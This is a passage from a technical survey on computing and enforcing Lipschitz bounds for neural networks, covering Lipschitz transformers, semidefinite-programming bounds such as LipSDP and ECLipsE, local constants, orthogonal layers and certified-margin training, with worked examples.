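Qi and colleagues wanted stable training more than certificates. Their LipsFormer trained stably without learning-rate warmup, the gradual start that transformers usually require, and two versions reached 82.7% and 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet. However, they enforce the Lipschitz constant only at the start of training, so the bound can grow with the weights afterwards.

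### Training under an enforced bound

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limits the weights at every training step. The model keeps dot products but divides them by k instead of √k, and it drops layer normalisation. Each residual block outputs a weighted average of its input and its branch, so a branch with Lipschitz constant 1 no longer doubles the bound.

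The attention is still a dot product, so its constant depends on how large its inputs can be. Newhouse and colleagues therefore compute the bound in two passes. First they cap the size of the token vectors that enter the network and work out how large the activations can become at each layer. Then they use those sizes to bound each attention layer and combine the constants. If the weight limits allow activations to grow with depth, later attention layers get larger constants and the bound grows very quickly.

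A model with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's text, predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, better than a public baseline's 1.47, though the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The results are much less encouraging for models with 145 million parameters trained to predict the next token of web text.

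| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4% |
| Weight norms at most 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms at most 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Weight norms at most 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| LipsFormer components | 10^130 | 30.1% |

The model that matched the baseline also used four times as much training text. Its bound of 10^264 is almost certainly a poor guide to its real sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline, so the model operates far from the worst case assumed in the calculation. Newhouse and colleagues multiply and add layer constants for simplicity and leave tighter methods to later work.

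### What the bounds mean for text

The bounds in this section fit pixel noise easily, because an image transformer computes its first tokens from the pixels with a linear map. They don't fit text noise as easily, because a language model looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. A token either stays the same or becomes another one, so its embedding can't move slightly, and a small ball around it contains no other token's embedding.

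A bound on embeddings still covers rounding, compression of the embedding table and deliberately added noise. It covers a misspelling only if the noise size is at least the distance between the old and new embeddings. Many misspellings also change the number of tokens, so the two inputs have different dimensions and the Euclidean distance between them is undefined.

Even for small embedding noise, a Lipschitz bound of 10 guarantees less than it seems to. Newhouse and colleagues measure a change by its root mean square (RMS), taking the largest value over all token positions. The web-text model outputs a logit for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. A logit change with RMS 1 then has a Euclidean length of about 224 and a range of up to √2 times that. If the embeddings change by an RMS of δ, the range of the logit change can therefore be as large as

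√2 × 224 × 10 × δ ≈ 3,170 δ.

The hyperbolic tangent bound guarantees that total variation stays below 0.1 only if δ is below about 0.00013. The embeddings have an RMS of up to 1, and two unrelated embeddings of that size differ by about 1.4, roughly 11,000 times the permitted change. For the Shakespeare model, which has only 65 characters to choose from and a bound of 2, the same calculation allows a larger δ, up to about 0.018. This is still far smaller than the change from replacing one character with another.

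In their 2026 review, Brau and colleagues report that they know of no transformer with certified radii on images comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they judge Lipschitz attention better suited to stabilising training than to certification. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales certified image classifiers to billions of parameters, borrows other ideas from transformers but leaves out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

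## Computing smaller valid constants for a trained network

The product bound uses only one number from each layer. If a trained network consists of linear layers and simple activation functions, a program can use the full weight matrices to find a smaller constant that is still valid. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the best-known method of this kind. LipSDP solves a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear function of the unknowns while keeping a matrix free of negative eigenvalues. The matrix entries also depend linearly on the unknowns, and standard software finds the global minimum.

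### One inequality for each unit

The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by u, its output therefore changes by v = su for some s between 0 and 1, and

v(u − v) = s(1 − s)u² ≥ 0.

Tanh and the sigmoid satisfy the same inequality. LipSDP uses nothing else about the activation function.

A network with one hidden unit, a ReLU(bx), shows how the inequality leads to a constant. Let the input change by d, so that u = bd and the output changes by av. The goal is the smallest H for which a²v² ≤ Hd² always holds, because √H is then a Lipschitz constant. Choose a multiplier t ≥ 0 and require

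Hd² − a²v² ≥ 2tv(bd − v) for all numbers d and v.

For any change that the unit can really produce, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the left-hand side is too. Moving everything to the left gives

Hd² − 2tb dv + (2t − a²)v² ≥ 0.

For b ≠ 0 and t > 0, this holds for all d and v exactly when 2t > a² and

H ≥ b²t²/(2t − a²).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = a², where it equals a²b². LipSDP therefore certifies |ab|, which is the exact constant.

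For a whole hidden layer, f(x) = A2 ReLU(A1 x), each unit gets its own multiplier. With these multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the condition is that the matrix with block rows

(H I, −A1ᵀΛ) and (−ΛA1, 2Λ − A2ᵀA2)

has no negative eigenvalues. Deeper networks have one such inequality per hidden unit, all combined in a single larger matrix. The offsets, such as b in the last layer, don't appear anywhere.

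In the worked example, A1 = diag(3, 0.5) and A2 = diag(0.5, 2), so the matrix splits into two channels. The first has constant 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the second has constant 2 × 0.5 = 1. H must cover both, so the certified constant is the larger value, 1.5, which is also the true value of L_f.

### Fewer multipliers and what they cost

Fazlyab and colleagues call the version with one multiplier per unit LipSDP-Neuron. Another version, LipSDP-Layer, uses one multiplier per layer and takes less computation. In the worked example, both channels must then use the same t. The best value for the first channel alone is t = 0.25, but t must be above 2 to keep 2t − 4 positive for the second. The best shared value is t ≈ 2.05, which gives a constant of 3.14 instead of 1.5.

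Because LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for each unit, its bound also stays the same when the weights into a ReLU unit are multiplied by c and the weights out of it are divided by c. Dividing that unit's multiplier by c² offsets the rescaling. The product bound can change under the same rescaling.

Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the product bound corresponds to one choice of multipliers. Both versions of LipSDP are therefore at least as tight as the product bound. Any multipliers that satisfy the matrix condition give a valid constant, even if they aren't the best ones, so a user can check a solver's answer separately by testing the condition at the multipliers it returned.

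### What the slope condition leaves out

The constant that LipSDP certifies holds for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity, which reduces the network to a product of its weight matrices. The constant therefore cannot be smaller than the spectral norm of that product, even when the ReLU network is much less sensitive.

For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1. The two units are never on together, but LipSDP's slope inequalities allow both to have slope 1. This would give x − (−x) = 2x, so LipSDP can't certify less than 2, which is also the product bound. LipSDP does better on 1/2 − ReLU(x − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x), the function from the earlier example with chained copies. With t = 1 for both units, it certifies the exact constant of 1 for a single copy, where the product bound is 2. The two units' effects would cancel if both were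 on, so allowing this impossible pattern doesn't raise the bound.

In one of the original experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues used the norm of the matrix product as a lower bound on the true constant. LipSDP's bounds were close to this norm on networks trained on MNIST, and they concluded that the bounds almost equalled the true constants. But for a ReLU network the norm can exceed the true constant, as the function x shows. The experiment therefore proves that slope information alone can't give bounds much smaller than LipSDP's for these networks, but the true constants could be lower.

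### An error in the most general version

The 2019 paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds inequalities between pairs of units. It applies the slope condition to the difference between two units' changes:

(v_1 − v_2)((u_1 − u_2) − (v_1 − v_2)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this inequality is false. Let the inputs of two ReLU units rise from −1.5 to 0 and from 0 to 1. Then u = (1.5, 1) and v = (0, 1), so the left-hand side is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper's version has an extra factor of 2 and should give −3. It prints −2, but the sign is what matters.)

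They also give a network for which the error produces a false certificate:

tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The network's graph resembles a cosine near zero, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both hidden units receive the same change in input, and the false inequality then implies that their outputs change equally and cancel, so LipSDP-Network certifies any positive constant, however small. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't use the pairwise inequalities, so their certificates remain valid.

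The error carried over into later work. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. A parameter τ controls how many units to couple, and Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) note in *ECLipsE* that only τ = 0 gives a valid certificate.

### Working through the network layer by layer

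On a computer with a 9-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues split deep networks into parts of five layers and multiplied the parts' constants. A network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units then took 708 seconds with LipSDP-Neuron and 216 seconds with LipSDP-Layer. Multiplying the constants reintroduces some of the product bound's looseness wherever two parts meet.

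ECLipsE avoids the cuts. Each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so the large matrix condition is equivalent to a sequence of small ones. In Syed and Hu's notation, with R in place of their M, the calculation keeps a matrix R_k that says how large the input change must have been. If v is the change in what enters layer k, then

‖d‖² ≥ vᵀ R_k v.

At the start v is d itself, so R_1 = I. To pass a layer with weights A_k and multipliers Λ_k, add its slope inequalities and take the worst v. This gives

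R_(k+1) = 2Λ_k − Λ_k A_k R_k⁻¹ A_kᵀ Λ_k.

The certified constant is the square root of ‖A R⁻¹ Aᵀ‖, where A is the final weight matrix and R is the final R_k, obtained after the last activation layer.

The methods differ in how they choose Λ_k. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program that also uses the weights of the next layer. The result can be slightly worse than that of LipSDP-Neuron, because the program fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches later layers. ECLipsE-Fast avoids optimisation altogether by using the formula

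Λ_k = I/‖A_k R_k⁻¹ A_kᵀ‖.

ECLipsE-GC, one of several other formulas that Syed and Hu propose, gives each unit its own multiplier, equal to the reciprocal of the sum of absolute values in the corresponding row of A_k R_k⁻¹ A_kᵀ. In the worked example, ECLipsE-Fast sets Λ_1 = I/9, which fits the first channel but is smaller than necessary for the second. ECLipsE-GC sets Λ_1 = diag(1/9, 4) and recovers the exact constant without a solver.

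The table also includes two randomly generated networks from Xu and Sivaranjani's tests. The ECLipsE-GC value comes from Syed and Hu, who regenerated the larger network with the published code.

| Method | Worked example | 20 layers of 80 units | Time | 100 layers of 100 units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 6 | 4.02 | – | 95.3 | – |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 4.27 | 3.54 | 0.05 s | 74.6 | 0.19 s |
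| ECLipsE-GC | 1.5 | – | – | 67.6 | – |
| LipSDP-Layer | 3.14 | 3.53 | 125 s | No result in 15 min | – |
| ECLipsE | 1.5 | 3.08 | 28 s | 57.7 | 189 s |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1.5 | 3.08 | 303 s | No result in 15 min | – |

ECLipsE's bounds here are almost as tight as LipSDP-Neuron's, and it is much faster. Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that the computation LipSDP needs grows with the fourth power of both depth and width. For ECLipsE, it grows linearly with depth but still with the fourth power of width, and ECLipsE failed to finish within 30 minutes on 50 layers of 300 units. ECLipsE-Fast reduces the growth with width to the third power and handled 50 layers of 1,000 units in under 16 seconds.

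No formula is best for every network. On a three-layer MNIST classifier with 100 units per layer, Syed and Hu lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound from 18.79 to 18.23 with ECLipsE-GC and to 17.32 with another of their formulas. With 200 or more units per layer, ECLipsE-GC did worse than ECLipsE-Fast. Since every formula gives a valid upper bound, a user can compute them all and keep the smallest.

(The tests also include CPLip, an older method by Combettes and Pesquet. Xu and Sivaranjani list CPLip bounds well below those of LipSDP, whereas Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP-Neuron tighter. The listed CPLip values are almost exactly half the LipSDP-Layer values in every network, so one of the programs probably has a missing factor of 2.)

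Even the best bound for the 100-layer network is only 39% below the product bound. Scaman and Virmaux found the product bound to be over 1,000 times too large for a trained ten-layer network, but random weights may behave differently. The true constants of these random networks are unknown, so the results show how the methods compare with each other but not how tight the bounds are.

Image classifiers are harder because most of their layers are convolutions. Both research teams suggest writing a convolution as an ordinary matrix. In that form, a convolution with 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 units. If ECLipsE-Fast's running time kept growing with the cube of the width, one such layer would take about a day on the laptop that needed 16 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 units.

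### A constant for each pair of classes

The bounds on probabilities and certified radii depend on the Lipschitz constants of logit differences, the largest of which is M. The earlier bound on M was the product D(W) L_f, but the same programs can bound M directly. The difference z_i − z_j is the output of a network whose last weight matrix is the single row w_i − w_j, and LipSDP can use this row in place of the full matrix.

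In the worked example, W directly follows A2 with no activation between them, so the two matrices merge. The difference between the first two logits is

z_1 − z_2 = ReLU(3x_1) − 4 ReLU(0.5x_2).

LipSDP-Neuron certifies the exact value, √(3² + 2²) = √13 ≈ 3.61. It is also exact for the other two pairs, at 4.61 and 3.35, so M = 4.61. The layer constants gave a bound on M of 19.0. Using the exact L_f reduces that bound to 3.16 × 1.5 ≈ 4.74, so in this network calculating M directly is only slightly better than using a good value of L_f.

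The gain can be much larger if the most sensitive feature hardly affects the differences between logits. Suppose the example had a third feature, 100x_1, with the same weight in every row of W. L_f would rise to about 100 and D(W) L_f to about 316. M would stay at 4.61, because the third feature shifts all logits equally and so cancels from every difference.

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, too many for a separate semidefinite program each. The layer-by-layer formulas avoid this problem. ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE-GC choose their multipliers without using the last weight matrix, so one pass through the network yields an R that works for every pair. Let K = W R⁻¹ Wᵀ, where W now stands for the final matrix after any merging. The constant of z_i − z_j is then at most

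√(K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij),

and a single matrix with one row per class gives all the pairwise bounds. For the worked example, ECLipsE-GC again gives the exact constants for all three pairs, while ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of 12.9 on M.

### Constants that hold near one input

The constants so far hold for every input, but noise of size ε keeps the input within a small ball around x. A local constant for that ball can be much smaller, because many ReLU units can't switch on or off within it.

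The calculation starts with the first layer, where each unit receives an input a·x + c, with a its row of weights. Inside the ball this input can change by at most ε‖a‖. If the input stays positive throughout the ball, the unit's slope is exactly 1, and if it stays negative, the slope is 0. Otherwise the slope can be anything from 0 to 1. The resulting limits on the first layer's outputs give limits on the inputs to the second layer, and so on through the network.

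Each entry of the Jacobian is a sum of products of weights and slopes, so the limits on the slopes give an upper bound on each entry's absolute value. The matrix of these upper bounds has a spectral norm at least as large as the Jacobian's everywhere in the ball. Because the ball is convex, that norm is a valid local Lipschitz constant. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) follows this general approach, with more refined limits than plain intervals.

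In the worked example, both units stay on for all noise up to 0.2, so the Jacobian of f is diag(1.5, 1) throughout the ball of radius 0.1. The local constant is therefore 1.5, no smaller than the global one. At x = (−1, 0.2), the first unit is always off, which lowers the local constant to 1.

A small network with one input and two classes shows how large the gain can be. Let the lead of class 1 over class 2 be

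2 − ReLU(x + 1) − 999 ReLU(x − 0.1) + 999 ReLU(x − 0.101).

At x = 0 the lead is 1. It falls with slope 1 as x rises to 0.1, then falls a thousand times faster until x = 0.101. The classes tie at x ≈ 0.1009. The global constant of 1,000 certifies a radius of only 1/1,000 = 0.001. In the ball of radius 0.1 around zero, the two units with weight 999 are always off, so the local constant is 1. A constant of 1 would certify a radius of 1, but it is valid only inside the ball, so the certified radius is 0.1. This is 100 times the global result and close to the true distance of about 0.1009.

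The certified radius depends on the size of the ball. With a radius of 0.11, the ball includes the steep part, so the local constant is 1,000 again and the certified radius falls back to 0.001. In practice, people try several ball sizes and keep the largest certified radius.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) warns that bound propagation becomes uninformative when the region is large. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its exact Lipschitz constant is 1. Propagation gives this constant in a ball of radius 0.5 around 1, where one unit is on and the other is off. If the ball contains zero, each unit could be on or off. The intervals then allow both slopes to be 1 at once, and the bound rises to 2.

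An exact search removes this slack by considering only combinations of active units that some input in the ball can produce. Jordan and Dimakis formulate it as a mixed-integer program, with an on-off variable for each undecided unit and linear constraints that tie these variables to the input. Each undecided unit can double the number of combinations, so the search can take exponential time. As a compromise, branch-and-bound methods divide the problem into cases, bound each case by a faster method and discard those that can't contain the maximum.

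In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) combine local information with LipSDP. They give each unit its own slope limits for the ball, such as 1 for a unit that is always on, and tighten these limits layer by layer. The amount of computation still grows linearly with depth. They report bounds well below the global ones, and for very small balls the bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. That norm is a lower bound on the local constant, so no method can certify a smaller value.

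On a real classifier, a local constant may be smaller than a global one mainly because knowing which units are on makes the calculation more accurate. The function needn't be much flatter near the input than elsewhere, and it was hardly flatter in the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues examined.

Local methods also differ in the norms they use. Jordan and Dimakis compute constants for the sum of absolute values and the largest absolute value, while the 2022 bound-propagation paper uses the largest absolute value. If a logit difference changes by at most K times the largest coordinate change in the input, it also changes by at most K times the Euclidean length of the noise, since no coordinate of a vector exceeds the vector's length. But for an input with d coordinates, K can be √d times larger than necessary for Euclidean noise, which is a factor of 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

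### Estimates from sampled gradients

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates a local constant without bounding the units. It works in four steps:

1. Draw batches of random points from the ball and compute the gradient of a logit difference at each.
2. Record the largest gradient norm in each batch.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima, and take the upper end as the constant.
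4. Divide the top class's lead by this constant to estimate a safe radius, up to the radius of the ball.

The fit is meant to allow for gradients larger than any in the sample, but it can't detect a steep region that every sample misses. In the network with the steep drop, that region covers 0.05% of the interval from −1 to 1, so there is about a 61% chance that 1,000 random points all miss it. Every sampled gradient then has size 1, and the maxima have no variation to extrapolate from. The estimated safe radius is 1, about ten times the distance at which the classes actually tie.

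Gradient sampling fails in the same way on Goodfellow's staircase, described in the first section. An analyst who knows about the staircase can ignore it when computing gradients, so the samples reflect the sensitive network behind it. This doesn't help when the steep region comes from ordinary weights, as it does here.

Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip has a similar limitation. It decomposes the weight matrices by their singular values and searches for the pattern of active units that gives the largest constant. The search has to be greedy on all but very small networks, so it can miss that pattern and return a constant that is too small. Xu and Sivaranjani leave SeqLip out of their comparison for this reason.

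Sampling is still useful alongside a certificate. The largest gradient norm observed is a lower bound on the constant if automatic differentiation is correct at that point. If it is close to the certified upper bound, that bound is nearly tight. CLEVER's extrapolated value can't be used as a lower bound, because it can be above or below the true constant.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Result | Region | Cost | Largest network in the tests above, or main limit |
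|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | Upper bound | All inputs | Fourth power of depth and of width | 20 layers of 100 units in 789 s; 500 layers of 100 in 708 s when cut into parts |
| ECLipsE | Upper bound | All inputs | Linear in depth, fourth power of width | 100 layers of 100 units in 189 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Upper bound | All inputs | Linear in depth, third power of width | 50 layers of 1,000 units in 16 s |
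| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Upper bound | Ball | Linear in depth | Gains little if the ball leaves most units undecided |
| Bound propagation | Upper bound | Ball | Layer-by-layer passes through the network | Loose when many units are undecided |
| Exact search | Exact constant | Ball | Exponential in the number of undecided units at worst | Small networks or small balls |
| CLEVER | Estimate without a guarantee | Ball | One gradient per sampled point | Any network whose gradients a program can compute |

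For a dense network of moderate size, ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE-GC take so little computation that there is no reason to use the product bound instead. If their constants are too large to certify predictions at the relevant noise level, ECLipsE or a local method is worth the extra time. For a large convolutional classifier, bound propagation over a small ball is the more practical of the methods with a guarantee, since it doesn't need the large matrices R_k.

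## Networks built to have a known constant

The methods in the previous section take a trained network and compute the smallest constant they can prove. A designer can instead build the network from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, so the product bound for the whole network is 1 before training begins. Brau and colleagues call this by far the most common design in the literature. Certifying a prediction then takes one forward pass, because the top logit's lead over the second-highest, divided by √2, is a certified radius.

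Dividing any network's logits by a proven bound on its Lipschitz constant makes them 1-Lipschitz but, like a change of temperature, does not change the certified radii. Larger radii come from layers whose Lipschitz bounds multiply to a value close to the network's true constant, and from training that uses the resulting bound.

### Why layers should preserve length

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. In the worked example, this turns A1 = diag(3, 0.5) into diag(1, 1/6) and A2 = diag(0.5, 2) into diag(1/4, 1). Each matrix now has norm 1, so the product bound on L_f is 1. But f multiplies the first coordinate by 1/4 and the second by 1/6, so its true constant is 1/4. The bound is four times too large, as it was before normalisation. If W is normalised too, the certified radius is still 0.125.

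An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so all its singular values are 1 and ‖Qu‖ = ‖u‖ for every vector u. Because it preserves length in every direction, misalignment between orthogonal layers can't loosen the product bound, which multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants. For any product of orthogonal matrices, this bound and the true Lipschitz constant are both 1. Any gap between the bound and a network's true constant must come from the activations, the final layer or layers that are only approximately orthogonal.

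### Clipping and penalties

The oldest methods for keeping the norms small act on ordinary weights during training. Luo and colleagues describe weight clipping, which forces each weight into a small interval such as −0.01 to 0.01. Clipping limits the spectral norm only indirectly, so a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with every entry equal to 0.01 still has a spectral norm of 10.

One method adds a penalty on the squared spectral norm of each weight matrix to the training loss. Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, instead penalise the squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I, which is zero only if the columns of W are orthonormal. With either method, training reduces the penalty and the classification loss together, so it usually minimises neither fully. The user must still compute an upper bound on each layer's norm afterwards.

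Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step of the right size on the Parseval penalty alone is a known method for orthogonalising a matrix, the Björck iteration:

W → W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each step of Björck orthonormalization replaces every singular value s of a weight matrix with s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. A layer can run a few of these steps on its free parameters and use the result as its weights. Training on the classification loss then can't move the weights away from orthogonality, though stopping after a few steps leaves them slightly short of it.

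### Orthogonal layers

Other layers use a formula that returns an exactly orthogonal matrix for any parameters. The Cayley transform first forms A = θ − θᵀ from a square matrix θ of free parameters, and then computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Take θ with rows (3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). The diagonal entries cancel, and A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). In general, if the upper right entry of a 2 × 2 matrix A is a, the transform gives the rows

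(1 − a², −2a)/(1 + a²) and (2a, 1 − a²)/(1 + a²).

For a = 0.5, the rows of Q are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular, so Q is orthogonal. It rotates the plane by about 53 degrees.

Gradient descent can change a freely, because every value gives a rotation. But the transform can't produce every orthogonal matrix. Luo and colleagues note that it misses those with an eigenvalue of −1. In two dimensions, these are the rotation by 180 degrees, which a approaches only as it grows without limit, and all reflections, such as diag(1, −1). A layer called BRO uses a different formula,

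Q = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ,

where θ has fewer columns than rows. With θ equal to the column (0, 1), this is exactly diag(1, −1).

In the worked example, a single rotation can give the same decision boundary near the input with a larger certified radius. Near x = (1, 0.2), class 1's logit exceeds class 2's by 3x_1 − 2x_2. The Cayley transform with a ≈ −0.099 gives the rotation matrix with rows (0.981, 0.196) and (−0.196, 0.981), which maps x to the logits (1.02, 0). These logits also tie where 3x_1 = 2x_2. The rotation has Lipschitz constant 1, so the certified radius is 1.02/√2 ≈ 0.72, which equals the true distance to the tie. The original layer constants gave a certified radius of only 0.125.

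For convolutions, the same formulas can act on the small channel matrix at each spatial frequency. This keeps the whole convolution orthogonal, but each layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even at test time.

*LipNeXt* instead updates orthogonal matrices directly. An ordinary gradient step would destroy orthogonality, so the optimiser multiplies each matrix by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. This exponential is always orthogonal. Since A is small, two to four terms of the exponential's power series beyond the identity are usually enough, and computing them adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Truncating the series introduces small errors, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data.

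The method works on matrices, not convolution kernels, so the network mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one position. The paper argues that nothing more general is available for a convolution that treats each channel separately: with wrap-around edges, it preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, 1 or −1. (The printed proof has a gap. It uses only the facts that the entries sum to ±1 and their squares sum to 1, which are also true of (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). On a signal with three entries, this kernel does preserve length. The claim is correct when the image is at least about twice as wide as the kernel.)

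### Layers built from a matrix inequality

A layer can also have constant 1 because its weights and activation satisfy a joint condition. The SLL layer is

x → x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where D is the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of the absolute values in θᵀθ. (The full version adds learned weights to these sums.) The row sums make D large enough that D − θᵀθ has no negative eigenvalues, and this matrix inequality is all the proof needs.

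Let the input change by d. The change entering ReLU is u = θᵀd; call the change leaving it v. The squared length of the output change is

‖d‖² − 4uᵀD⁻¹v + 4vᵀD⁻¹θᵀθD⁻¹v.

By the matrix inequality, the last term is at most 4vᵀD⁻¹v, so the total is at most

‖d‖² − 4 Σ v_i(u_i − v_i)/D_i,

where D_i is the i-th diagonal entry of D. The slope inequality from LipSDP states that v_i(u_i − v_i) ≥ 0 for every unit. The output therefore never changes by more than ‖d‖.

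The Sandwich layer uses two matrices with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, which a version of the Cayley transform supplies:

x → 2Aᵀ ReLU(Bx + b).

With u = Bd, the slope inequality gives ‖v‖² ≤ vᵀBd, and hence

‖2Aᵀv‖² = 4‖v‖² − 4‖Bᵀv‖² ≤ 4(Bᵀv)·d − 4‖Bᵀv‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

(The table in Brau and colleagues' tutorial omits the factor 2. The layer is then still valid, but its constant is at most 1/2, so a chain of ten would lose a factor of about 1,000.)

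*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to residual blocks with several inner layers. It factors LipSDP's large matrix, which reduces the condition on that matrix to a condition on one small matrix per layer. For the inner layers, these small matrices follow the same recursion as the R_k in ECLipsE. ECLipsE runs the recursion on finished weights, whereas LDLT computes the weights from formulas that keep every matrix in the recursion positive.

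Juston and colleagues also compared six types of layer on 121 classification datasets from the UCI repository, which are tables of measurements. Every network had four hidden layers, a normalised final layer and the same rule for its width. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. At radius 72/255, Sandwich layers had the highest average certified accuracy, at 55.9%, followed by one version of LDLT at 52.9%. The other version had almost the same accuracy as Sandwich on unmodified inputs, about 72%, but its margins were smaller, so its certified accuracy was only 42.9%.

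The comparison doesn't control for the number of parameters. The largest Sandwich networks had 1.5 million parameters and the largest orthogonal ones had 0.7 million. Still, the LDLT networks show that a more general family of layers doesn't necessarily give better certificates.

### Activations that don't shrink the gradient

A certified radius equals the true distance to the class boundary only if the top logit's lead shrinks at the fastest rate the Lipschitz bound permits all the way there. The gradient of the lead must therefore keep its length as it passes back through every layer. Orthogonal matrices preserve its length, but ReLU often doesn't. If the gradient arriving at two units is (0.6, 0.8) and the second unit is off, ReLU passes back (0.6, 0), which is 40% shorter. The same loss in each of ten layers would leave 0.6% of the original length.

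The absolute value function shows how limiting each weight matrix to norm 1 restricts a ReLU network. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, but both weight matrices have norm √2. Scaling each down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, and no other network with one hidden ReLU layer and weight norms of 1 is steeper on both sides of zero. This is because steep slopes on the two sides require different groups of active units, and both groups count toward the same norm limit.

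Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units into small groups and sorts the values in each. In a group of two, (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). Sorting only rearranges the values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and preserves the length of every gradient. GroupSort also solves the problem of representing |x| with norm-constrained weights. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer, with weights (1, −1)/√2, outputs |x|. Both weight matrices have norm 1, and the slope of the output has magnitude 1 on each side of zero.

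The absolute value works as an activation for the same reason, since its slope is always 1 or −1. *LipNeXt* shows that sorting pairs is the same as rotating each pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. Neighbouring orthogonal layers can absorb the rotations, so the two activations are equally expressive. LipNeXt applies the absolute value to three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this gave 85.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for sorting.

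A layer that uses ReLU can still preserve length. With one coordinate, θ = 1 and b = 0, the SLL layer is x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, but the residual connection passes them through. More generally, if the columns of θ are orthonormal, each unit that is on reflects a small change in the input along one direction, and each unit that is off leaves that direction alone. The layer therefore preserves the length of the change at every input where no unit is at its kink.

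### Training for certified margins

A built-in constant doesn't make the margins large. Brau and colleagues compare a 1-Lipschitz network with an ordinary ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin is 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin is only 0.34, which certifies a radius of about 0.24. Training must increase this margin.

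GloRo networks, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, do this by adding one more class, "not certified". As Brau and colleagues describe it, the logit of this class is

z_⊥ = (largest logit among the other classes) + √2 L ε,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the logits and ε is the radius to certify. The added term is the most by which noise of size ε can reduce the top class's lead. If the top logit exceeds z_⊥, no such noise can change the prediction.

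In the worked example, the logits are (3, 0.4, −1.7), the layer constants give L ≈ 14.7 and ε is 0.1. The extra logit is therefore 0.4 + 2.08 = 2.48, and class 1 still has the largest logit. At ε = 0.2 the extra logit is 4.56, which is greater than 3, so the network would not certify the prediction.

Training applies the usual cross-entropy loss, −log of the correct class's probability, to all the logits, including the extra one. At ε = 0.1, the extra logit lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.923 to 0.596 and raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.52, so an input that had almost stopped affecting the weights affects them strongly again. The network can reduce the loss by increasing the margin or lowering L, unless its layers fix L at 1, in which case only the margin can change.

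Tsuzuku and colleagues' earlier Lipschitz-margin training adds the same √2 L ε to the logits of all incorrect classes instead of creating a new class. In the example, this gives class 1 a probability of 0.600, so the two methods have nearly the same effect. Later losses vary the target between inputs. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the target to the class that is currently closest. The loss for BRONet, a network built from BRO layers, does less to increase margins that are already large enough.

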